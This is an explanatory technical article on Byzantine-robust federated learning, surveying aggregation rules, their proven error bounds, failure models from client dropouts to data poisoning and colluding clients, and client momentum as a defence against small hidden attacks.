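# Byzantine-robust federated optimisation: changing the training procedure to withstand faulty and malicious clients

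## How federated training works and how one client can ruin it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners, who do not share it. Each owner's device, called a client, uses its own data to compute an update to the model, and a central server combines the updates. A client may be a phone or a hospital's computer. The server cannot check the updates against the raw data, because that data never leaves the clients. Byzantine-robust federated optimisation is the study of how to train a good model when some clients send wrong updates, either through a fault or on purpose.

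### A round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for phones, which hold private messages and photographs, upload slowly and have fairly fast processors, so each phone does a lot of computing between uploads.

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, here written w. A loss function measures how badly the model fits some data. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. One round of federated averaging then runs as follows:

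1. The server picks a random share of the clients and broadcasts the current model to them.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data. It splits the data into small batches and, for one batch after another, replaces w with w − ηg, where g is the gradient on that batch and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.
3. Each client reports its new model to the server.
4. The server averages the reported models, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

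A client makes K updates, called local steps, before it reports. A client with 600 examples that goes through them 20 times in batches of 50 takes 240 local steps. In the experiments of McMahan and colleagues, taking many local steps cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending a gradient after every step.

Averaging whole models can work if they start training from the same point. The same researchers trained two small networks to read handwritten digits from a shared starting point, and the average of the two did better on the full training set than either network alone. The average was bad when the networks started from different random points. In federated training, the broadcast at the start of every round gives the clients a common starting point.

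If every client takes one gradient step on all its data, averaging the models gives the same result as averaging the gradients and letting the server take the step. Much of the theory of robustness deals with this simpler case, and so do the examples below.

Honest clients, meaning those that follow the procedure on their own data, still send different gradients for two reasons. The first is gradient noise. A client that uses a random batch only estimates its true gradient, which is the gradient on all its data. The variance of that estimate is written σ², and larger batches reduce it. The second is heterogeneity, written ζ², which is the average squared distance between the honest clients' true gradients and their mean. It arises because people type and photograph different things, and no batch size removes it. Both matter for security because the server cannot determine from an odd-looking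 gradient alone whether it came from an unlucky batch, an unusual user or an attacker.

### One bad client

Suppose the model has a single parameter and five clients send gradients. Four are honest and send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. The fifth sends −100. The four honest gradients average 1.0, but all five average −19.2, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction, about nineteen times as far as it should have moved.

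Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one client can make the average of n gradients equal any vector U by sending n times U minus the sum of the other clients' gradients. In the example, sending −4 brings the average to exactly zero and stops training for that round. Weighting the clients differently doesn't help, since the proof covers every fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights. This exact attack requires knowing what the other clients sent, but the cruder attack with −100 requires no knowledge, and a broken sensor could produce it.

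McMahan and colleagues knew that clients might send corrupted updates, but put the problem outside the scope of their work. The researchers who took it up borrowed the term "Byzantine" from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which asks how the generals of an army camped around a city can agree on a plan when some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". A Byzantine client may likewise send anything, by accident or by design. Of n clients, b are Byzantine, a fraction δ = b/n. The definition is deliberately pessimistic, because a defence that works against arbitrary messages also works against a crash, a bug or a clumsy attack, provided that few enough clients are affected.

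### Replacing the average

The obvious fix is to replace the average with a statistic that one extreme value can't move arbitrarily far. Lamport and colleagues had already suggested a majority vote or a median for combining the generals' reports. The median of the five gradients above is 1.0 whether the fifth client sends −100 or −1,000,000.

Real gradients have millions of coordinates, and a median can be extended to many dimensions in more than one way. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each coordinate separately. For the trimmed mean, the server discards a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurately a model can learn under both rules. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs.

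Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, returns one of the clients' vectors unchanged. The server scores each vector by summing its squared distances to its n − b − 2 nearest neighbours, and keeps the vector with the lowest score. If the server summed the distances to all the vectors instead, two Byzantine clients could collude. One would send an enormous vector to shift the centre of the whole group, and the other would send a vector at the shifted centre, which the server would select. Krum's original guarantee requires n > 2b + 2. A common variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors.

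Most of these rules require the server to see each client's report, which conflicts with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the average. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) avoids this conflict for the geometric median by approximating it with a few successive secure averages, which roughly triples the communication. The resulting guarantee is weaker. It allows clients to corrupt their data or models arbitrarily but assumes they carry out the averaging steps faithfully, so it does not cover fully Byzantine clients.

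### How good a rule can be

A server can withstand the −100 and still be useless. Yin and colleagues point out that a server that always outputs zero is immune to Byzantine clients but learns nothing. A useful definition of robustness must therefore be based on how close the server's output is to what it would have computed with the honest clients alone.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give such a definition. Let x̄ be the average of the honest inputs, let x̂ be the rule's output, and suppose the expected squared distance between any two honest inputs is at most ρ². The rule is robust if

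E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

for some constant c and for every δ up to a limit, the breakdown point. With no Byzantine clients the rule must return the honest average exactly. It must do the same when all the honest inputs agree. In between, the permitted error grows in proportion to the fraction of Byzantine clients and to the spread of the honest inputs.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses a closely related definition that makes rules easier to compare. It combines c and δ into one coefficient, κ, and measures spread as the honest inputs' mean squared distance from their average. The squared error must be at most κ times that spread for every possible set of inputs and every choice of which n − b of them are honest. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) tightened the known bound for Krum and gave the first proof that MultiKrum, which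 practitioners had long preferred to Krum, is robust. The table applies the published formulas to a case where 10% of clients are Byzantine, and adds each rule's output on the five gradients above.

| Rule | Output on 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, −100 | Proven upper bound on κ at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −19.2 | none |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 6.6 |
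| MultiKrum (averaging n − b vectors) | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Trimmed mean (one value off each end) | 0.97 | 0.84 |

These are proven upper bounds, so they don't rank the rules by how well they work in practice. Bareilles and colleagues found that some bounds others had described as tight were loose.

No rule can bring κ down to zero, as Allouah and colleagues prove with a simple example. Suppose two of ten clients are Byzantine, and the server receives eight zeros and two ones. If the eight zeros are the honest inputs, the honest clients agree perfectly and a robust rule has to output 0. If instead the two ones are honest and two of the zeros are Byzantine, the server receives the same ten numbers, so it must still output 0. The honest average is now 0.25 and the spread is 0.1875, so the output has a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the spread. In general, the same argument shows that κ is at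 least b/(n − 2b), which is close to δ when δ is small and equals 0.125 at δ = 0.1.

Hedging with an output between 0 and 0.25 does not avoid the error, as Karimireddy and colleagues show with a version in which the honest inputs are random. In one case, every client is honest and a few of them draw a large value. In the other, all the honest clients send zero and the Byzantine clients forge the large values. At least half the time, the server cannot tell the two cases apart, and the right answers differ enough that any rule must have a squared error of order δρ².

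More clients do not help with this part of the error. Yin and colleagues derive the consequence for the finished model on a well-behaved class of problems (strongly convex ones, where the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum). If n clients hold s examples each, no algorithm can guarantee an error in the parameters below the order of

(δ + 1/√n) / √s.

Adding clients shrinks only the second term in the brackets. More data per client shrinks both terms, but this result depends on the assumption that all clients draw their data from the same source. When their data differ, part of the error remains no matter how long training runs.

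The same kind of argument shows why robustness is impossible once half the clients are Byzantine. Suppose half the clients send 0 and the other half send 1. Either half could be the honest one, and the server cannot tell which from the values alone. The possible error grows with the gap between the two values, so it has no bound. If more than half the clients are Byzantine, they can also pass as a unanimous majority by all sending the same value. This limit assumes that the server has no other information, such as trusted data or a way to check the clients' work.

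Lamport and colleagues proved a stricter limit for the generals, more than two-thirds of whom must be loyal if they can exchange only oral messages. A traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat, and the loyal generals must still reach the same decision. In federated training, each client reports once to a single server that everyone trusts, so it cannot send conflicting reports to different recipients.

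### Failure with no attacker present

In the bounds for the two medians and Krum, κ does not shrink towards zero as δ does, which a single figure at δ = 0.1 cannot show. Allouah and colleagues show why with an evenly split input, in which 500 honest clients send −1 and another 500 send +1. The honest average is 0, but if one Byzantine client also sends +1, the majority is at +1 and all three rules return +1. One client in about a thousand has caused an error as large as the standard deviation of the honest inputs. The trimmed mean avoids this problem because it still averages most of the values on both sides.

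Robust aggregation rules such as the median and Krum can fail even when every client is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues consider an odd number of honest clients, each of which sends +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum's choice are always +1 or −1, however many clients there are. In this example the error changes sign from round to round. In another of their examples, the median is too low in every round, however many clients take part, because the honest values follow a skewed distribution with mean 1.5 and median about 1.26. They also prove that there are simple training problems with only honest clients on which ordinary averaging converges to the best model but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum never do.

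Another experiment tested this on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Each of the ten classes was half as common as the one before, so the two most common made up about 75% of the images. The data was shuffled and divided equally among 16 clients, so no client's data differed systematically from another's, and there were no attackers. Each client computed its gradient from one image at a time. Images of the same digit give similar gradients, so in most rounds the gradients formed one or two large clusters, with a few outliers from the rarer digits. The medians and Krum kept picking from the large clusters, so the model learned only two digits and its accuracy stopped at about 75%. The trimmed mean was not limited in this way.

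Centred clipping, a rule that the same researchers introduced, did not either. The server starts from a reference point, usually the previous round's result, and averages the clients' differences from it after shortening any that exceed a set length. Rare but honest gradients still contribute to the average, while huge ones have limited influence. The guarantee is weaker than the experiments might suggest, because the proof covers at most 10% Byzantine clients and gives a constant c of 4,000.

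A batch of one image is an extreme setting, and Karimireddy and colleagues accept that medians may be good enough for ordinary image tasks with large batches, where the noise is close to a bell curve. They warn about small batches, lopsided data and language tasks, and federated learning on phones can easily combine all three. A rule that treats rarity as suspicious will then tend to throw out what unusual users contribute, and overall accuracy may barely change.

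### What else can change

A new aggregation rule changes only the fourth step of the round. The medians and Krum work poorly largely because honest gradients vary so much, and much of that variation depends on the earlier steps. Clients can send a running average of their past gradients, known as client momentum, instead of the latest gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues use this against attackers who push slightly in the same direction every round. Clients can also use earlier gradients to correct a noisy one, which reduces the noise further. The server can keep a record of how each client has behaved.

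Federated averaging also has three settings that McMahan and colleagues chose for speed: the share of clients in each round, the number of passes each client makes over its data, and the batch size. The share determines how many reports the server compares and how likely a round is to contain a Byzantine majority. The passes and the batch size together fix K, and so affect how far honest models drift apart before the server receives them. Designers can also change the loss that training minimises, or have the server check some of the clients' work instead of only comparing it with other clients' work.

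## Deciding which failures the training must withstand

Each of these changes adds computation or communication, or reduces accuracy, so a designer first has to choose a failure model, which specifies who can fail, how, how often, with what knowledge and to what end. The Byzantine client is the most pessimistic choice. Many failures in federated training are milder, and a defence built for the worst case can handle them badly.

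### From lost connections to a dishonest server

The mildest failure is a client dropping out. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a production system with about 10 million active devices a day. On average, 6% to 10% of devices dropped out because of computation errors, network failures or changes in their eligibility. To compensate, the server typically selected 130% of the devices it needed, which also let it ignore the slowest. Losing a client now and then does little harm. In the experiments of *Keep It Simple* (2023), accuracy barely changed when one client missed a quarter of the training. The effect does depend on which client is missing, though. When a client's participation fell from 50% to 25%, accuracy dropped by almost 10% for one client and by less than 5% for two others.

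A software bug can make a client compute on the wrong data without anyone noticing. In an example from *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (2019), an app update inverts the pixel intensities of images on some devices, and a handwriting model then misclassifies most of their images. Engineers who could look at the images might spot the mistake, but the images never reach the server. The proposed remedy is to train image generators with federated learning and privacy safeguards, then inspect the synthetic images. In one experiment, half of the devices had the bug. This matters when choosing b, because clients that run the same software can all fail together, and no aggregation rule works once half of all clients have failed.

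Labels can be wrong too. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests federated methods on artificial label noise, human annotators' mistakes and systematic errors. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026) found that hospitals disagree about the contour of a structure, leave structures out, add extra ones or confuse one label with another, and that these errors occur both singly and in combination. Such noise may affect some examples at every hospital, whereas the Byzantine model assumes that a few clients are wholly unreliable and the rest are wholly honest.

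Some people mislabel data on purpose. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, give the example of hackers inside a large organisation who mark spam as "non-spam" to weaken a filter that all its users train together. Their clients follow the training procedure exactly, except that the labels are false. Data poisoning is broader, because the attacker may also alter the inputs or invent examples. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of threats, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, that if a certification process protects the labels, an attacker can change the images imperceptibly so that correctly labelled examples still mislead the model.

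A client under an attacker's full control doesn't have to train. It can send an enormous vector, as in the example with −100, or one built to resemble an honest gradient. Several such clients can also collude, as two did against the weakened version of Krum. In a Sybil attack, one person or a small group creates many fake clients, which raises the Byzantine fraction δ. The supply of fake accounts can be very large. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) cites Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion of them in 2019. An attacker who can create clients freely can also abandon any that the server has learned to distrust.

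The server may be the dishonest party. According to Raj P V and colleagues, a malicious server can manipulate the global model directly, attack the aggregation step, and inspect individual clients' updates unless secure aggregation hides them. Robust aggregation offers no protection because the server applies the aggregation rule. Outsiders may also intercept messages between clients and the server.

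### What an attacker can see and do

Attackers with the same aim can have very different powers. The table lists five properties that a failure model should fix.

| Property | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Alters a client's training data | Alters the messages a client sends |
| Model inspection | Sees an old copy of the model, from a round its client joined | Sees the current model throughout training |
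| Collusion | Controls clients that act separately | Coordinates clients within a round, or passes information to clients in later rounds |
| Participation rate | Takes part in one round | Takes part in every round |
| Adaptability | Fixes the attack before training starts | Adjusts it as training proceeds |

In evasion, a third attack vector, the attacker feeds misleading inputs to the finished model rather than interfering with training. Making training robust to bad clients does not address evasion.

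The setting determines many of these properties. If the server samples a few thousand phones per round from hundreds of millions, any given phone will probably take part once or never. Ten hospitals that train a model together may all take part in every round, so one bad hospital has far more influence and can adapt to what it observes. It can also mount a time-coupled attack, which adds a distortion in the same direction every round, each time too small to notice. A single phone can't do this, but someone who controls many phones can have each continue where the last one stopped.

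The server can seldom keep the model secret, since it sends the model to every client it selects. The attacker's aim also matters, because ruining overall accuracy requires a large change to the model, while a backdoor (behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs) can leave overall accuracy intact.

### Which failures a Byzantine defence covers

Several of these failures are special cases of others. A client with accidental label noise sends the same messages as an attacker who chose the same wrong labels deliberately. Poisoned labels are one form of poisoned data, and the inverted-pixel bug is equivalent to poisoned data. Poisoned data is a special case of arbitrary messages because, as *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) points out, an attacker can compute gradients on a poisoned dataset and send them. A silent client also counts as sending an arbitrary message if the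 server replaces the missing message with a fixed value such as zero. A guarantee against b Byzantine clients therefore covers any mixture of these failures that affects at most b clients.

A defence that tolerates 20% Byzantine clients does not cover a bug on half the phones or a few wrong labels at every hospital, because both affect more than 20% of clients. An attacker may also be able to poison the data on many more devices than they could take over completely. So a designer who switches from poisoned data to arbitrary messages, but assumes fewer Byzantine clients, has not necessarily chosen the more cautious model. Tolerating more Byzantine clients also does not protect against a dishonest server.

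### How much harm bad data can do

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that in some personalised systems, an attacker who can only choose data can do as much harm as one who can choose messages. In these systems, every user has a local model, and a shared global model links these local models. Training minimises each local model's loss on its user's data plus a penalty for its distance from the global model. The user reports only the gradient of that penalty, which is the pull of the local model on the global one.

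Suppose an attacker can steer the global model to some target by sending false gradients that settle towards a fixed value. The proof turns this into data poisoning in two steps:

1. The attacker finds a fixed false local model that exerts the same pull on the global model.
2. The attacker generates inputs, labels them with the false model and submits enough of them for training to reproduce that model. From then on, the ordinary procedure sends the required gradients.

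The second step depends on a property the researchers call local PAC* learning, which means that a user who supplies enough consistent data ends up with a local model close to the one they want, whatever the other users supply. Honest users would want this property, and linear and logistic regression have it. The theorem also requires a constant learning rate and convex losses, which have no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck.

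The poisoner is also harder to detect, because they can hand over the whole dataset and prove that every computation was correct. In content moderation, where people disagree about what is abusive, they can also insist that the labels are their honest opinion. Changing the objective limits the damage. With a squared-distance penalty, a local model's pull on the global model grows without limit as the two move apart. Replacing the squared distance with a smoothed version of plain distance caps every user's pull, and in the researchers' experiments this stopped attackers from manipulating the model arbitrarily.

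This equivalence concerns a server that adds up the gradients it receives, so it leaves open what happens when the server uses a robust rule. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, address that case for a single shared model. They ask whether a Byzantine defence is overkill if the attacker can only poison data, and answer no. On a class of problems that includes strongly convex ones, no algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an error below the order of

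δζ² / μ

against poisoned data, where μ is larger when the loss rises more steeply around its minimum. Client momentum with a trimmed mean achieves the same order against arbitrary messages. The lower bound comes from the same ambiguity as the example with eight zeros and two ones, except that the numbers are now the clients' data.

The same work covers bad examples scattered among all the clients, which is closer to ordinary label noise. If a fraction q of each client's examples may be corrupt, in addition to a fraction δ of wholly poisoned clients, the unavoidable error is of order (δζ² + qσ²)/μ, where σ² measures how much the gradients of one client's good examples vary. Keeping the error to this order requires a defence on the clients as well as on the server. When clients differ from each other more than examples differ within a client, a given number of corrupt examples does more harm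 if it fills a few clients than if it is spread evenly.

These results leave open how well the model performs on new data when clients train repeatedly on fixed datasets. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, show that Byzantine clients can do more harm than poisoned data in this setting. They study stability, which is how much replacing one honest training example can change the trained model's loss. An unstable procedure may fit its training examples much better than new ones.

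Their attack exploits a Byzantine client's freedom to react. Half the honest clients send +C and half send −C, so the honest average is zero. The Byzantine clients send a value somewhat above +C, and the server's robust rule, which averages the most tightly grouped n − b messages, drops the −C group. But if one training example on an honest client changes, the Byzantine clients detect this and switch to an enormous value. The rule then discards their messages and averages the honest ones, so the model barely moves, and changing that one example has produced a very different model. A poisoned client can't make this switch, because it fixes its data before training and then sends real gradients of the same smooth loss.

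For convex losses and this rule, poisoned data adds instability in proportion to b/(n − b). Byzantine clients can add instability of at least order √(b/(n − 2b)) once they make up a third of all clients. These expressions equal 0.5 and 1 with 5 bad clients out of 15, and 0.88 and 2.6 with 7. Below a third, nobody has proved that the gap between the two is more than a constant factor, although in a numerical test with 15 clients the Byzantine attack did more harm than poisoning at every b from 1 to 7.

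A zero-knowledge proof lets a client show that it computed an update from a dataset it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. Boudou and colleagues conclude that such proofs would limit a Byzantine client to the harm it can do through poisoned data, but that the server would still need a defence against that data.

### When the plain average is the better defence

The lower bound for poisoned data assumes that the attacker can place poisoned examples anywhere. An attacker who can change only labels is much more limited, and Peng and colleagues show that the ordinary mean can then outperform the robust rules.

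Softmax regression is a standard linear classifier that assigns a probability to each class. For one image with pixel values *a*, the gradient for a class's parameters is *a* times the predicted probability, minus *a* if that class is the label. A false label changes which class gets the subtraction, but it doesn't change *a*. The whole gradient is at most twice as long as *a*, whatever the label.

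The analysis rests on two distances, both of which must hold at every possible model:

- ξ is the greatest distance between any honest client's true gradient and the average of the honest clients' true gradients.
- A is the greatest distance between any poisoned client's true gradient and that same honest average.

ξ measures worst-case heterogeneity, whereas ζ² measures the average. One unusual hospital among a hundred can therefore make ξ large while hardly affecting ζ².

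The bounded-disturbance assumption is that A is finite. Each poisoned client then shifts the average by at most A/n, so together they shift it by at most δA, and the mean's squared error is at most δ²A². This bound doesn't help against Byzantine clients, who can make A as large as they like. With false labels, however, A has a limit. When each client holds a different class, Peng and colleagues proved that A is of the same order as ξ for softmax regression, and they found the same pattern when they measured both quantities in neural networks.

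A robust rule, by contrast, may treat an unusual honest client as poisoned, so its error depends on ξ even when the attack is weak. The next table gives the error floor, the error that remains however long training runs, when A and ξ are of the same order. Error is the squared length of the gradient of the honest clients' average loss, which is zero at a stationary point. FABA is a rule that repeatedly discards the message furthest from the average of those that remain. The last two columns apply the published formulas, in multiples of ξ² and with constants omitted.

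| Rule | Order of the error floor | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | δ²ξ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lower bound for any method that treats clients alike | δ²ξ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The upper bound on the trimmed mean's error grows without limit as δ approaches one half, and FABA's does so as δ approaches one third. The mean's upper bound has the same order as the lower bound at every δ. Upper bounds don't prove that the other rules do worse than the mean in practice. The omitted constants also matter, since for the trimmed mean they include a factor of up to nine times the number of honest clients.

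The experiments used ten clients, one of them poisoned. The poisoned client changed each digit label d either to 9 − d or to the label that was least likely under the current model. With softmax regression on MNIST, the result depended on how the researchers divided the data. When every client's data came from the same distribution, all the robust rules stayed close to the accuracy without an attack, and the mean was clearly worse. When each client held one class, every rule lost accuracy, but the mean lost least. With one class per client, the mean also did best for small neural networks on MNIST and for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

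Giving each client one class is an unusual test because the poisoned client holds all the training images of its digit. Even a server that removed only that client could not teach the model that digit. Results for intermediate splits are more informative. The following selection is for a two-layer network on MNIST, where a smaller β means that clients' data differ more. LFighter, a defence designed for false labels, sorts gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser one.

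| β | Poisoned client's labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.03 | 60% | 93.7% | 92.1% | 84.8% | 84.5% | 82.5% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 75.1% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
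| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

The paper's title overstates these results. When the poisoned client flipped all its labels, the mean came first only at β = 0.01, and at β = 0.1 it trailed LFighter by 11 points. The mean did best when clients differed greatly and the attack was partial. The results with no flipped labels are the most troubling for the robust rules, which lost between 3 and 14 points even though there was no attack.

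The effect also appears in networks without a server, where clients average their models with their neighbours'. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten clients, one of them poisoned, on two network layouts, with each client holding data for one digit. The weighted mean performed well on both layouts, but the robust rules did much worse than it on one. A robust rule's performance depends on the share of poisoned clients among a client's neighbours, which can be much higher than the share in the whole network.

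Protection against arbitrary messages can therefore reduce accuracy when the real failure is a batch of false labels. Using the mean when clients can send arbitrary messages can do more harm, because the mean offers no defence against a client that sends −100. Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when clients' data differ enough, or when the disturbance from false labels is comparable to that difference. The server can't measure either quantity reliably, since it doesn't know which clients are honest. Choosing the mean makes sense only if something else, such as control over the clients' software, ensures that clients follow the procedure.

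### A worksheet for fixing the failure model

1. **What could make many clients fail at once?** Count the clients that share a software version, a data supplier or an owner. If one fault could reach half of them, no aggregation rule will be enough by itself.
2. **Can a client send anything, or only honest computations on bad data?** If nothing enforces the procedure, assume arbitrary messages. If something does, write down what it is and who could get round it.
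3. **Which parts of the data could be wrong?** False labels on real inputs do limited damage to a gradient, but invented inputs may not.
4. **Are the bad examples concentrated in a few clients or spread over all of them?** If they are spread out, the clients need a defence of their own.
5. **How often does the same client take part, and what does it see?** A client that joins every round can adapt, and can add up small distortions.
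6. **Can one person control or create many clients?** If so, b should count everything that person could control, including clients that don't exist yet.
7. **How different are the honest clients?** Run the planned defence with no attacker and check accuracy for the most unusual clients separately, because the overall figure can hide their losses.
8. **Who runs the server, and may it see individual updates?** A dishonest server needs a different kind of protection, and secure aggregation rules out most ways of comparing clients.
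9. **What counts as harm?** A drop in overall accuracy, poor results for a small group and a hidden backdoor call for different tests.

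## Having clients send averaged gradients

Time-coupled attacks succeed because a server that compares clients within a single round can't easily spot a distortion smaller than the ordinary differences between honest clients. In client momentum, the main defence against these attacks, each client sends a running average of its gradients, which reduces the noise in those differences.

### Attacks that hide in the noise

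Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, worked out how far an attacker can shift a value before robust rules reject it. They assume that the honest clients' values for any one parameter form a bell curve. Suppose the attacker controls 24 of 50 clients and the server takes the median. The attack then has three steps:

1. The attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest values from the data on their own clients, without spying on anyone else.
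2. They look for a value that about two of the 26 honest clients will exceed. On a bell curve, it lies about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. (Baruch and colleagues arrive at 1.75, because they apply the percentage to all 50 clients.)
3. All 24 of the attacker's clients send this value. With 24 honest values below it and two above, it is the median.

The attacker does the same for every parameter in every round. Noise from honest clients largely cancels out over time, but a constant shift accumulates. If the noise has standard deviation σ and is independent from round to round, it adds up to about 10σ over 100 rounds, while a constant shift of 0.3σ adds up to 30σ.

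Krum is even easier to fool, because it uses the total distance between vectors. Suppose each of d coordinates has variance s². Two honest vectors are then about 2ds² apart in squared distance. A vector shifted from the mean by one standard deviation in every coordinate is also about 2ds² from each honest vector, but it is at distance zero from the attacker's identical copies, so Krum's score favours it.

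On CIFAR-10, with about a fifth of the 51 clients Byzantine, a shift of one standard deviation cut accuracy by 66% under Krum and by 45% under the trimmed mean, relative to 59.6% without an attack. Bulyan, which combines those two rules, lost 52%. The plain average lost only 28%, because averaging in the honest clients' gradients reduced the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation. But a single client sending −100 can still ruin the average, and Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker could assign one client to do this.

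Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, attacked the direction of the step. A small step lowers the loss only if the server's output points broadly the same way as the true gradient, meaning that their inner product is positive. The output can be close to the true gradient without meeting this condition. Suppose three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two Byzantine clients send −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1, so a server that uses the median steps in the wrong direction.

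This danger grows as training succeeds, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise from random batches remains. Xie and colleagues proved that when honest clients outnumber Byzantine ones by one, an attacker can make the median point the wrong way on average once every coordinate of the true gradient is small enough. With 13 honest clients and 12 Byzantine ones, the attack works when each coordinate is smaller than about 0.29 standard deviations of its noise. The attacker sends large vectors opposite to the gradient to defeat the median, but small opposing vectors work better against Krum because they stay close to the honest ones.

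### Why the server needs to know who sent what

A better rule for combining gradients within a single round would not solve the problem. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no method can solve it if shuffling the clients' names in each round leaves the method's result unchanged. Such a method may use gradients from earlier rounds, but not information about which client sent each one. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum are all methods of this kind.

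The theorem concerns μ-strongly convex losses. For such a loss, a model at distance r from the best one has a loss at least μr²/2 above the minimum, so μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. On some of these problems, any method in the class leaves an expected gap between its final loss and the minimum of at least the order of

δσ² / μ.

When μ is small, the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a slight error in the gradient moves the apparent minimum a long way. The bound therefore grows without limit as μ approaches zero. The proof also holds only if there are at least 4(1 + ln T) Byzantine clients, which is about 41 for 10,000 rounds.

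It extends the earlier one-round argument about forged large values to many rounds. The example has one parameter w, with μ = 1 and σ = 1, and 1,000 clients, of which up to 120 may be Byzantine.

- **Everyone is honest.** A client's gradient is usually w, but with a probability of 2% it is w − 7.07. The average gradient is then w − 0.14, and the best model is w = 0.14.
- **Some clients are Byzantine.** Honest clients always send w, so the best model is w = 0. In each round, about 20 of the Byzantine clients send w − 7.07, and the attacker varies the number at random to imitate the other situation.

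In both situations, the server receives about 980 copies of w and 20 copies of w − 7.07. With probability at least one half, 120 clients are enough for the imitation in every round. A server that ignores which client sent which value therefore has to give the same answer in both situations, and it can't be right in both. If the server kept records for each client, it could tell the situations apart. After 100 rounds with only honest clients, a typical client has sent w − 7.07 about twice, whereas in the other situation 880 clients have never sent it.

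The records help only if the same clients are Byzantine throughout. If the attacker can change which clients are Byzantine between rounds, the lower bound applies to every algorithm.

The theorem also covers server momentum, a common technique in which the server averages its own past outputs. When the server takes a median of the clients' gradients, it matters whether the clients or the server average over time, because a median that is 0.3 too high in every round is still 0.3 too high after the server averages it over 100 rounds. It would not matter if the server took a plain average of the gradients. Averaging over time leaves the attacker less room to hide only if it happens before the server combines the clients' messages.

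### The client momentum algorithm

Each client i stores one vector, mᵢ, which starts at zero. A round then runs as follows:

1. The server broadcasts the current model w.
2. Each honest client computes a gradient gᵢ on a random batch of its data.
3. The client updates its average: mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ.
4. The client sends mᵢ to the server. A Byzantine client may send anything.
5. The server combines the vectors it receives with a robust rule, which gives m̂.
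6. The server takes a step: w ← w − ηm̂.

The momentum coefficient β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0 the client sends its latest gradient, as before. At β = 0.9 the latest gradient has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on.

If the noise is independent from round to round, this averaging multiplies its variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β) once the average has settled. It leaves a constant shift unchanged. The table compares the noise with a hidden shift of 0.3σ.

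| β | Approximate number of gradients averaged | Standard deviation of the noise | Shift of 0.3σ, as a multiple of that noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | σ | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23σ | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07σ | 4.2 |

At β = 0.99, the shift that was hidden among the honest gradients is more than four standard deviations from the honest mean. An attacker who knows β will respond by sending a smaller shift, so momentum limits the harm a careful attacker can do but doesn't expose them. A robust rule's permitted squared error is proportional to the squared spread of the honest inputs, so at β = 0.99 it falls to about 0.5% of its value without momentum.

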